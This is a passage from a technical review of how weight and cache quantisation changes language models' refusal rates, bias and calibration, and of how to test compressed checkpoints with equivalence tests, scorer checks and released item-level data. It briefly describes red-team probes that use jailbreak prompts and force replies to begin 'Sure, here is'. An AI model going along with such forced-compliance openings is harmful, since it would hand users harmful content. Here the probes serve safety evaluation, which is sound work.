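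| Measure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change at 4 bits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected detector | 58.0% | 59.4% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard (a larger classifier) | 59.2% | 60.9% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusals, human-calibrated | 63.6% | 64.8% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful answers, human-calibrated | 28.0% | 27.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

At 4 bits, the detector counted 4.7 points fewer refusals. About 2.6 of those points had become harmful answers, and 1.0 had become harmless responses that were not refusals. The other 1.1 were still refusals that the detector missed. A safety report that treated all 4.7 points as harmful answers would therefore have overstated the shift from refusals to harmful answers by about 80%.

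Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. At 4 bits, the refusal rate measured by the detector fell by 18.5 points for SmolLM2-1.7B and by 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused almost every harmful request before and after 4-bit rounding, but its refusals of harmless requests fell by 15.2 points. In the half-billion-weight Qwen, refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points. These figures for harmless requests come from WildGuard alone.

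#### How firm the human estimate is

The two annotators agreed only modestly before they resolved their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.380 across all four labels and 0.425 for refusals versus all other labels.

The 95% interval for the rise in harmful answers, 1.7 to 3.5 points, also looks more precise than it is. It assumes that the share of harmful answers within each group is the same before and after compression, a milder form of the assumption the study warns against. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, there would be no rise. The 51 labelled responses from the 16-bit and 4-bit models cannot rule this out, because they put the shift anywhere between −23 and +31 points.

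The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. For all eight models, WildGuard and the corrected detector gave the same result on whether refusals rose or fell at 4 bits.

### Four scoring rules, four results

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording, but evaluators must still choose how to determine the model's answer. Cloze scoring appends each option to the question separately and picks the one with the highest log-probability, either summed or averaged over its tokens. Lettered scoring lists all the options as A, B and so on, and picks the most probable letter.

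Abbas and colleagues applied these rules to SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, a test in which the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. The table gives the change in accuracy after 4-bit rounding.

| Scoring rule | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Cloze, averaged over tokens | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed over tokens | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, correct answer always first | −13.6 |
| Lettered, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

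The same rounding therefore looks helpful, harmless or harmful depending on the rule.

Answer length probably explains much of the gap between the two cloze results. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), HaluEval's correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and always picking the shorter answer would score 95.9%. Summing token log-probabilities favours short answers because every token lowers the total.

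Suppose the correct answer has 3 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.0, and the made-up one has 14 tokens with an average of −1.9. The sums are −6.0 and −26.6, so summing picks the correct answer, while averaging picks the made-up one. If rounding lowers the made-up answer's average to −2.1, averaging switches to the correct answer and summing still picks it. The averaged score improves, although the model may be no better at recognising made-up answers.

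Lettered scoring has a different weakness, because small models often choose an answer by its position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came last. In all eight cases, NF4 significantly changed how often models picked the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three. On TruthfulQA, where the correct answer comes first, lettered scoring found significant changes in 10 of 32 tests and cloze scoring in none of 48.

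Position preference does not fully explain the disagreement between cloze and lettered scoring, though. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have reduced it only to about 0.77. Averaging the lettered score over every rotation of the options raised the correlation only to 0.13.

The choice of scoring rule also affects the evidence on social bias. Hua and colleagues used averaged cloze scoring for BBQ and found that models gave almost no probability to "can't tell". In Abbas and colleagues' tests on ambiguous BBQ questions, the uncompressed Llama-3.2-1B chose such an answer 0.6% of the time with cloze scoring and 47.8% of the time with lettered scoring. Some of the flips that Hua and colleagues counted might therefore not occur if the prompt listed all the options.

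### Answers that depend on the rest of the batch

Software usually processes prompts in batches, and the other prompts in a batch can affect the answer to each one. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. In fast software, the order depends on the shape of the batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the resulting differences can swap the two most probable tokens, even under greedy decoding.

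LLM.int8() magnifies these differences because it rounds activations as well as weights. If a scaled activation is 41.4999 in one batch and 41.5001 in another, it rounds to 41 in the first and 42 in the second, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 1.

Abbas and colleagues measured the effect by scoring 500 HaluEval questions in several batch arrangements with six models. Rearranging the batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of answers at 8 bits, at most 0.6% at 16 bits, and at most 0.4% with NF4, which keeps activations at 16 bits. Repeating the same arrangement changed no answers. Depending on the model, rearranging the 8-bit batch changed 57% to 119% as many answers as compressing the model from 16 bits to 8. Even adding blank tokens to individual questions changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers in the three models tested.

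LLM.int8() also uses the whole batch to select which extreme input dimensions to keep at 16 bits, so this step was another possible cause of the batch dependence. When Abbas and colleagues switched the step off, the dependence remained in five of the six models. It disappeared in every model when they kept all activations at 16 bits, so rounding the activations is enough to cause it.

Average rates were much more stable than individual answers. When the researchers shuffled the order of the harmful requests, only 4% of SmolLM2-1.7B's 8-bit responses stayed identical, and 35 of the 520 refusal labels changed, compared with one at 16 bits. Yet 8-bit rounding raised the refusal rate by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other. This sensitivity to order may partly explain why Dutta and colleagues saw several times as many flips with LLM.int8() as with 8-bit GPTQ. The flips are a real effect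 of the method, but which questions flip can depend on the batch.

At 16 bits, batching seems to rarely change whether a model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals counted as changes. The corrected rate was about 0.16% of all responses tested. In a separate test of 55 suspect prompts, software designed to give the same result in any batch reduced changed labels from 22 to zero.

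The reference model's number format can also affect the results. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that the same model gives different outputs in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit formats that round differently. Abbas and colleagues ran Gemma-3-1B in FP16, although Google released it in BF16. When they used BF16 as the reference, 12 of 14 measured changes at 4 bits kept their direction and significance.

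### Confidence losses that are shifts towards one answer

Researchers often use expected calibration error to measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model can do well on this measure even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If the correct answer is yes for 62% of the questions in a test, a model that always answers yes with 60% confidence has a gap of 2 points. If compression makes it always answer no with 55% confidence, its accuracy drops to 38% and the gap grows to 17 points, although the model is no worse at telling yes questions from no questions.

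The largest increase in error that Abbas and colleagues found, 0.154, was of this kind. It came from the 4-bit version of SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The model could hardly tell the two answers apart before or after rounding, but its share of yes answers fell from 58% to 19%. When the researchers removed this shift by adding a constant to the log-odds of yes, the 4-bit model's error was 0.031 lower than the 16-bit model's.

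The next largest increase, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, also became a small decrease after the same correction. This model could tell the answers apart reasonably well, but its share of yes answers had fallen from 48% to 38%. Of the 80 changes in calibration error, 11 had intervals that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and six of the 11 were improvements.

A shift towards "no" is still a change in behaviour, and a user who asks yes-or-no questions would notice it. A constant correction can reverse the shift but cannot restore lost knowledge, so the two problems need different remedies.

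### Which earlier findings hold up

Small measured changes are the least reliable. Several of the 4-bit AWQ changes compared earlier were between 1 and 4 points, and a modest change in a detector's error could produce or hide a difference of that size. Findings that depend on the choice of judge, such as the rise in stereotypes that Ferrara reports and the loss of refusals that Kadadekar reports in a 3-bit Llama, are also weak.

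A large change is more convincing if different kinds of instrument detect it. Chen and colleagues' result for Llama shows that size alone is not enough. In Kadadekar's study, the language model that judged the answers also detected the largest losses. If the true refusal rate had stayed at 90%, the judge's sensitivity would have had to fall by about 56 points to produce a measured loss of 50 points.

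Judges can be unreliable too, but probably not to that extent. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of a response raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful responses that safety judges missed.

Judge error therefore probably doesn't explain Kadadekar's largest drops in refusal rate, but a difference in prompt formatting might. The drops look more unusual beside Abbas and colleagues' results. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 0.4 points with NF4, while the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ version fell by 61.8 points on requests from the same collection.

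This criticism also applies less to findings that people checked directly, such as the linguists' ratings in Kharinaev and colleagues' study. The large losses in mathematics that von Rad and colleagues report do not depend on refusal phrases or a preference for one option, although a compressed model could lose points by formatting its answers differently. Almeida Felicio's comparisons of token probabilities do not require a judge.

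These results don't show how large the problem is for bigger models. Abbas and colleagues tested no model above 1.7 billion weights and did not test GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF. Larger models may use more standard refusals and have weaker position preferences, which would make the instruments more stable. Chen and colleagues' results hint at this. Compressing the cache lowered the keyword count by 11.5 points in a 4-bit Qwen with 3 billion weights, but by only 1.5 points in one with 7 billion.

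*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's responses do worse on another's, so a judge's error rates on a small model's responses may not apply to a large model's. Abbas and colleagues suggest a direct test that would work at any model size, in which people label the original and compressed models' responses to the prompts where the measured outcome changed.

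## How to test one compressed model

Published claims that a compressed model matches its original rarely specify how large a difference would count as a failure. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 17 such claims from method papers, model cards and software documentation, and judged 16 of them eligible. None of the 16 declared a margin, meaning the largest acceptable difference, before the evaluation, or released the results for each test item that would let someone else check the claim. These omissions don't make the claims false. Ten of the 16 evaluations used enough test items to support a margin of 2 percentage points and one did not. Singh could not assess the other five because they reported too little.

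Those claims were about general quality, but a test of refusal or stereotypes needs the same things. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Define the behaviour and choose the prompts.
2. Declare the largest acceptable change.
3. Fix the chat template, decoding settings, batch size and serving software.
4. Run the original model and the compressed checkpoint on the same prompts.
5. Check the scorer against human labels for both models.
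6. Report the changes in each direction beside the net change.
7. Run an equivalence test at the declared margin.
8. Release the result for every prompt.

### The prompts and the margin

A developer testing refusal has to include both harmful and harmless requests, and also decide which prompts to average over. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a study of language models that simulate people, notes that an average effect can be zero because the effects in different subgroups cancel out. So a developer who wants to claim that refusals survived in English, Korean and Arabic needs a separate result for each language.

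The margin should depend on how the model will be used. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measures how the software around a model affects its safety scores, uses 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. The effect of a 2-point loss also depends on the original model's refusal rate. If the original refuses 98% of harmful requests, the compressed model answers twice as many, but if the original refuses 70%, the compressed model answers only about 7% more.

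Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that the limits don't have to be symmetrical. For example, a developer could accept a fall of up to 1 point in the refusal rate for harmful requests but a rise of up to 3 points. Lakens also suggests that researchers with no other basis for setting limits use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. That may suit psychology, where theories seldom predict exact effect sizes, but it is a poor rule for safety because a developer could justify looser limits by running fewer prompts.

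A margin chosen after seeing the results can't test them, because it is always possible to pick one wide enough for them to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore presents margins calculated from its own data only as limits on the effects it can rule out. One of its replications, with 33 items, could rule out only effects larger than 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

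### Changing only the weights

Any difference in set-up between the original model's run and the compressed model's run can look like an effect of compression. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, scored Llama-3.3-70B on a set of benchmarks before and after 4-bit rounding, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The loss was much smaller when they checked some answers from the same checkpoint in different software, so they suspect a bug in the serving program, vLLM.

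Evaluation settings can change a model's test outcomes as much as compression does. Singh ran one unchanged Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights under five alternative set-ups, and each changed 0.84 to 1.59 times as many outcomes as quantising the model did on average.

The fixed settings should match the ones people will use. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the deployed system's batch setting, along with ordinary questions to see whether other answers change just as often. The hardware should also stay fixed, because it too can change answers under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* recommends 32-bit arithmetic for reproducible research, but a test at 32 bits would not fully show how a model behaves when people run it at 16 bits.

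#### Running the original model twice

Running the original model a second time shows how many outcomes change without compression. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same run of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.3% of the scored answers flipped between right and wrong. Changing the software, the number of processors or their type flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. A checkpoint with 4-bit weights flipped 12.6%, so most of those changes came from compression. If only 2% had flipped, there would have been little reason to attribute the changes to compression.

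The size of this background noise varies by model. In Kadadekar's tests of 15 models, changing the batch conditions altered between 0% and 2.39% of a model's outcomes. A figure from another model is therefore a poor substitute for a control run on the model being tested.

Repeat runs matter even more when a model samples its answers. Suppose the original model refuses a request with probability 90%. Two independent runs of it will give different outcomes 18% of the time. If compression lowers the probability to 80%, the original and compressed models will differ 26% of the time, and only the extra 8 points reflect compression. Sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing the average refusal rates reduces this noise.

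### Checking the scorer

Compression can change a detector's error rate, so people should label responses from both models, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Abbas and colleagues suggest starting with the prompts where the scorer's result changes. With 800 prompts and 8% churn, that leaves only 64 pairs of responses, so it is practical to label them all.

The scorer can also miss real changes, so the labelled sample should include some pairs where the scorer reported no change. With only 100 labelled refusals from a model, though, an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by about 6 points in either direction, which is twice a 3-point margin.

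Scoring needs to be checked even when a test has definite answers. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final number from each GSM8K solution, and one model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text.

### Reporting churn beside net change

Singh also collected public item-level results for 1,707 comparisons between a quantised model and its original, covering models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The median churn was 12.0% and the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points, so churn was about five times as large. Within a typical comparison, the ratio was closer to four. In 145 comparisons, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these some answers had changed between right and wrong.

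Better compression methods reduced churn but did not much change its ratio to net change. Median churn was 13.7% for community-made quantised versions of 2023 models and 4.8% for newer versions from one company, Red Hat. In both groups, median churn was about 5.2 times the median net change. These results cover only what people chose to publish, so they do not represent quantised models in general. They also include some changes that would have occurred in a repeat run.

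High churn alone does not show that a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights and activations and found that 8.7% of its scored answers flipped, with no detectable loss of accuracy. They criticise Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation without measuring how many occur anyway.

That criticism is fair for accuracy, where one right answer is usually as good as another. It applies less to refusals, because a new refusal may not make up for a lost one. A report should therefore give the numbers of lost and new refusals separately, much as Nikolić and colleagues do for right answers.

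### Why failing to find a difference is not enough

McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two models' yes-or-no results on the same prompts. It uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If compression has no average effect, each change is equally likely to be a lost refusal or a new one. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which calculates the probability of getting at least the observed number of losses in that case. With more than 20,000 questions, it detected accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points.

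A low probability is evidence of a loss, but a high one may only mean that too few decisions changed for the test to detect a loss. If eight decisions change on 100 prompts, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only when at least seven of them are lost refusals. With six lost refusals and two new ones, the refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points, but the result is not significant. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based this conclusion on a non-significant result alone.

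Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the two models differ by at least a chosen margin. The method comes from pharmacology, where researchers may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It usually consists of two one-sided tests. For a margin of 3 points, one tests whether the data rule out a fall of 3 points or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a rise that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models count as equivalent within that margin.

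Researchers can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval. If $b$ refusals are lost and $c$ are new among $n$ prompts, then

$$\text{net change} = \frac{c-b}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the net change, and the checkpoint passes if the whole interval lies within the margin. The table shows four hypothetical tests, each with 8% churn and a margin of 3 points.

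| Prompts | Lost | New | Net change (points) | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | −2.0 | −6.6 to +2.6 | no | no |
| 800 | 36 | 28 | −1.0 | −2.6 to +0.6 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 450 | 350 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 | yes | yes |
| 800 | 52 | 12 | −5.0 | −6.6 to −3.4 | yes | no |

The first test is inconclusive, although someone who checked only for statistical significance might report no loss. The third test shows a real loss that is too small to matter by the declared standard.

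Kübler and colleagues report standard errors, so the same analysis can be done on real checkpoints. The 8-bit Llama's accuracy rose by 0.04 points, with a 90% interval from −0.27 to +0.35. This interval is much better evidence of unchanged accuracy than finding no significant loss. Leaving the weights alone but using 8 bits for the key-value cache and the attention calculation lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with an interval from −1.10 to −0.48. The loss is clear, but this version would pass at a 2-point margin. The 4-bit version lost 1.73 points and would narrowly fail, because its interval extends to −2.09.

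Most published comparisons seem too small to show either a significant difference or equivalence. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, 69% of the older comparisons in Singh's collection and 78% of the newer ones showed neither.

### How many prompts the test needs

The required number of prompts depends on the margin and the expected churn. For each prompt, the refusal count changes by −1, 0 or +1. If compression has no average effect, the variance of this change equals the churn, so the standard error of the net change is $\sqrt{\text{churn}/n}$. Singh plans the number of prompts with

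$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times \text{churn}}{\text{margin}^2}$$

The first number sets the error rate at 5%. The second aims for 80% power, which is the chance that the test succeeds when there is truly no difference. With 8% churn and a margin of 3 points, this gives

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times 0.08}{0.03^2} \approx 550$$

With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, it gives 1,855. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

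However, 550 prompts give only about a 60% chance of passing both one-sided tests. Each test has an 80% chance of passing, but the estimated change will be too low to pass in 20% of studies and too high in another 20%. Lakens's formula replaces 0.842 with 1.282, which gives 80% power for the two tests together.

| Churn | Margin | To rule out a loss only | To rule out a change in either direction |
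|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3 points | 550 | 762 |
| 12% | 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 12% | 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |

Singh's figures for full equivalence are therefore about 28% too low, although the ten adequately sized evaluations in the audit would still have enough items. Singh's figures are correct if the developer only wants to show that refusals have not fallen too far, because that requires only a single one-sided test.

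The assumption of no true difference is also optimistic. If compression actually lowers the refusal rate by 1 point, only 2 points of the 3-point margin remain. With 8% churn, the test then needs about 1,240 prompts instead of 550 to rule out a loss of 3 points or more. A checkpoint whose true loss equals the margin should fail no matter how many prompts the developer runs.

Churn is hard to guess from a test's difficulty. In Singh's collection, typical churn was 14.0% on MMLU and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. At a 2-point margin, the first formula gives 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. Singh has no churn figures for refusals, so a developer would need to estimate churn from a small pilot run.

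Many safety tests use too few prompts to show that a loss is within a narrow margin. Kadadekar's comparison of quality and refusal seems to have used 220 prompts per checkpoint. At 8% churn, a test of that size has 80% power to rule out a loss of about 4.7 points, and less power to rule out a smaller one. Kadadekar describes the study's thresholds as practical tolerances and recommends a formal equivalence test to anyone who needs to certify a particular checkpoint. The largest losses with AWQ and GPTQ are far outside any plausible margin, so they are too large by either method.

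Testing several behaviours takes even more prompts, because a checkpoint with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Averaging the five behaviours into one score would make the test easier to pass, but a rise in one could hide a fall in another.

### Rare failures

The formula breaks down for rare behaviours, since an expected churn of zero would mean that no prompts are needed. Suppose a checkpoint gives no harmful answers in $n$ independent samples. If its true rate of harmful answers were $r$, the probability of seeing none would be $(1-r)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

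$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 300 samples without a failure, the limit is 0.99%. A service that received a million such requests could still give almost 10,000 harmful answers. A developer needs 2,995 samples without a failure to bring the limit down to 0.1%, and nearly 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

Even if the original and compressed models both give no harmful answers in 300 samples, compression could have raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.01% to 0.9%. The samples also have to be independent. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts give less information about how a model responds to other harmful requests than one answer to each of 300 different prompts.

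#### Looking where changes are likely

A developer can find problems with fewer prompts by focusing on those where the original model is nearly undecided. Rane (2026) tested this with image classifiers in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*. Before converting each classifier to other formats, Rane selected the 200 training pictures on which its top two answers were closest. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 changed its answer on 51 of these pictures but only 10 of 200 random ones. The selected pictures also exposed all 40 conversions that had changed at least 0.5% of decisions in the main test.

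To test refusal, a developer could sample several responses to each request from the original model and select the requests it refuses only some of the time. Nobody seems to have validated this as a way to find refusals that compression removes, but Kübler and colleagues tried a similar method on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They ran the original model ten times with sampling and proposed dropping questions whose outcome never varied. This removed almost half of the questions, but the rest still included 86% of the flips that 4-bit rounding caused.

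The other 14% are a reason for caution, because a lost refusal may be most serious when the original model always refused the request. A selected set of prompts also exaggerates how often decisions change overall. It works well as a first check, but the equivalence test should use prompts that represent the intended use.

### Testing a file or testing a method

These steps all test a single file, but GPTQ and AWQ produce a different file for each calibration sample. Rane made two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 with the same method but different calibration pictures. Each version can be expected to differ from the original on about 4% of test pictures, and the two versions differed from each other on 3.4%.

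To see how calibration data affects the choice of method, Singh compared 4-bit GPTQ with 4-bit AWQ on four Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using MMLU and GSM8K. For each model, Singh drew five calibration samples from C4, each with 128 passages of web text, and gave both methods the same passages. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, at least one sample reversed which method scored higher. The table shows GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's, in percentage points, for two of these five combinations.

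| Calibration sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.6 |

Someone who used only the fourth sample would have concluded that GPTQ was better for Llama, although AWQ did better with the other four.

The evidence from MMLU is stronger than that from GSM8K. Singh used 14,042 MMLU questions, and scores varied more between calibration samples than the limited number of questions could explain. The GSM8K test had only 1,000 problems. The Qwen comparison has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none of its five differences is clearly distinguishable from zero. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K.

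On MMLU, GPTQ's scores also varied more between samples than AWQ's for all four models, but GSM8K showed no consistent pattern. The MMLU result fits the earlier explanation that GPTQ depends more on how inputs vary together in the calibration text.

More prompts cannot remove the variation between checkpoints. GPTQ's MMLU scores for Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the five samples. Even with unlimited questions, a 90% interval for the method's average score, based on five checkpoints, would extend about 1.4 points either side. If refusal rates varied as much, five checkpoints would be too few to show that GPTQ keeps the refusal rate within 1 point. A developer could still show this for a particular file, but would have to repeat the test for each new one.

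### Releasing the results

The released data should include an identifier for each prompt, both models' responses and labels, the software settings, and a hash of each model file so that others can confirm they have the same files. If harmful responses are too dangerous to publish, others can still use the labels to calculate churn and run the equivalence test with their own margin, but they would need the responses to try a different scorer. Singh estimates that item-level results for a benchmark with a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes.

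Such data can also reveal errors that average scores hide. While assembling the collection of public results, Singh found 36 cases in which the original and quantised models shared no test items. Anyone who compared only the average scores would have attributed the difference to compression.

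## How to test whether retained function predicts retained behaviour

Testing one compressed checkpoint does not tell a developer whether the next one needs the same test. To skip it, the developer would need a general rule, such as "if MMLU accuracy stays within 1 point of the original's, the refusal rate stays within 3 points". Let $f$ be the function score and $b$ the rate of the behaviour, with $M$ for the original model and $M'$ for the compressed checkpoint. The rule is then

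$$|f(M')-f(M)| \le m_f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |b(M')-b(M)| \le m_b$$

where the developer declares both margins in advance. A checkpoint breaks the rule if its function score stays within $m_f$ but its behaviour moves by more than $m_b$. The number to report is the failure rate, the share of function-preserving checkpoints that break the rule.

### How often the rule fails

Kadadekar's audit allows a rough estimate of how often compressed models that retain function still lose refusals. Nine of its 45 compressed checkpoints stayed within 2 points of the original's quality, but their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points. At least three others lost more than 2 points of quality, so at most 42 checkpoints retained function. The failure rate among those was therefore at least 9 in 42, or 21%.

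This average combines formats with very different failure rates. At least seven of every nine AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints broke the rule, while for GGUF it may have been as few as two in 33. An audit of the same models could therefore have reported a failure rate near 6% or near 80%, depending on which files it included, so the rate is hard to interpret without a description of the checkpoints tested. The higher figure is also less certain because, as noted earlier, the AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints may not have received the same prompt format as their baselines.

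An audit should report how often behaviour changed in checkpoints that kept their function and in those that lost it. If the rate were 5% in both groups, the function score would be useless as a screen, even though few of the checkpoints that kept their function had changed behaviour.

Finding no failures at all proves less than it seems to. The formula for rare failures in the previous section also applies to checkpoints, and for 20 independent ones it gives

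$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%$$

as the upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 checkpoints without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Compressed copies of the same model are not independent, because they start from the same weights and the same margins. Suppose the 20 checkpoints are five copies each of four models. If the pass or fail results for copies of the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 checkpoints provide about as much information as 6.7 independent ones, and the limit rises to 36%. If copies of the same model always pass or fail together, the 20 checkpoints provide only as much information as four, and the limit is 53%. Adding new model families therefore helps more than adding compression formats.

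Measurement error can also make a checkpoint appear to fail. With 8% churn and 200 prompts, a checkpoint whose refusal rate has not changed will appear to have moved by more than 3 points about 13% of the time. With 800 prompts, this happens about 0.3% of the time. Running the equivalence test from the previous section on each checkpoint reduces this problem.

### Pooled correlations and unseen models

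Researchers often summarise many checkpoints with one correlation between function and behaviour. A single correlation can mislead when the relation differs between models. In the invented example below, each cell gives the change in quality and then the change in refusal rate, both in points.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2, −4 | −6, −12 | −10, −20 |
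| Model B | 0, −12 | −1, −8 | −2, −4 |

In model A, refusals fall as quality falls. In model B, the checkpoint that kept all its quality lost the most refusals. The correlation between quality and refusals is 1 for A and −1 for B, but pooling all six checkpoints gives 0.75. A developer who relied on the pooled correlation would approve model B's first checkpoint, which has lost 12 points of refusals.

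Kadadekar's data have this mixture of signs. Coherence, for example, correlated positively with refusal in two models and negatively in four.

Any threshold fitted to one set of models has the same problem. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, refusals collapsed at 6 bits in a Qwen model but only at 2 bits in a Gemma model. Someone who had tested only Gemma might have approved a 4-bit cache for every model.

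A predictor needs to be tested on models and compression methods that were not used to build it. Kadadekar's leave-one-out check of the refusal-wording score did not meet this standard. A stricter check would leave out a whole model family, fit the score on the others and use it to predict the behaviour of the omitted family, then repeat this for each compression method.

Even without overfitting, the evidence for that score is limited. None of the 23 checkpoints it rated as low risk was a problem case, but if those checkpoints were independent, up to 12% of checkpoints with that rating could still be problem cases. The share of unique refusal openings alone caught nine of the ten problem cases, so combining four features caught only one more. The change in refusal rate caught only eight, which is odd because lost refusals define the category. The screen may have counted refusals differently.

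### Comparing the candidate predictors

Only some measures use the behaviour's own prompts. Some are available before compression, which would let a developer choose a safer compression method instead of rejecting a model that has already been compressed.

| Predictor | Uses the behaviour's prompts | Available before compression | Could indicate direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | no | no | no |
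| Perplexity | no | no | no |
| KL on general text | no | no | no |
| KL on the behaviour's prompts | yes | no | no |
| Internal probe, such as movement towards refusal | yes | no | yes |
| Behaviour-specific sharpness | yes | yes | no |
| Slope of the behaviour along the actual error | yes | no | yes |

Accuracy predicts refusal poorly, as von Rad and colleagues' near-zero correlation showed. Perplexity predicts it little better in Kaya's results. One of Kaya's tests forces a model to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Under plain 4-bit rounding, Qwen2.5-3B's loss on the original model's harmless replies rose by 0.144 nats per token, and it gave harmful content after the forced opening 6.2 points more often. MXFP4 raised the loss more, by 0.265 nats, but changed the harmful share by only −0.7 points. Bits per weight did not predict changes in the harmful share either.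 In two versions of this model at 5.0 bits per weight, the share changed by +4.1 and −1.2 points, and only the first change was significant.

KL on general text tracks how many answers change, but not whether they get better or worse. Nikolić and colleagues also tried more relevant text, measuring KL only on responses to instructions, but among near-original files its correlation with benchmark scores was still just −0.03 for Qwen and −0.21 for Devstral. KL was 8% to 22% higher on individual programming tasks that a compressed model failed than on those it passed.

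KL divergence might predict retained behaviour better for refusal than for programming, because a refusal often depends on a few opening tokens. Kaya found that when Llama-3.2-3B had to begin its replies to jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", its 10.3-point fall in compliance shrank to 1.3 points. This suggests measuring KL over the first few tokens of the model's own reply.

#### Probes and sharpness

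An internal probe can indicate which way a model's behaviour will change, but so far not reliably. Across 15 altered versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found a non-significant correlation of −0.44 between internal movement towards refusal and compliance. The 4-bit version moved further from refusal on ordinary jailbreak prompts than in the forced-reply test, but its compliance rose only in the forced-reply test.

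Probes that compare directions also need a noise estimate. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.965 between a model's refusal direction before and after 4-bit rounding. Estimating the direction from two separate halves of the data gave a cosine of about 0.98, so rounding rotated the direction by more than the estimation error, despite the high cosine. Kadadekar's cosines, all above 0.97, would need the same comparison before anyone could call the directions unchanged.

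Behaviour-specific sharpness has more theory behind it than tests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which tested fine-tuning and not compression, measured curvature separately on 100 safety prompts and 100 science questions. Safety depended on fewer directions, and the small sample cannot explain the difference because both samples were the same size. Safety training also made the safety curvature much smaller overall, and later fine-tuning raised it again in some layers. Because training can change sharpness, a developer would have to measure it on the exact model they plan to compress.

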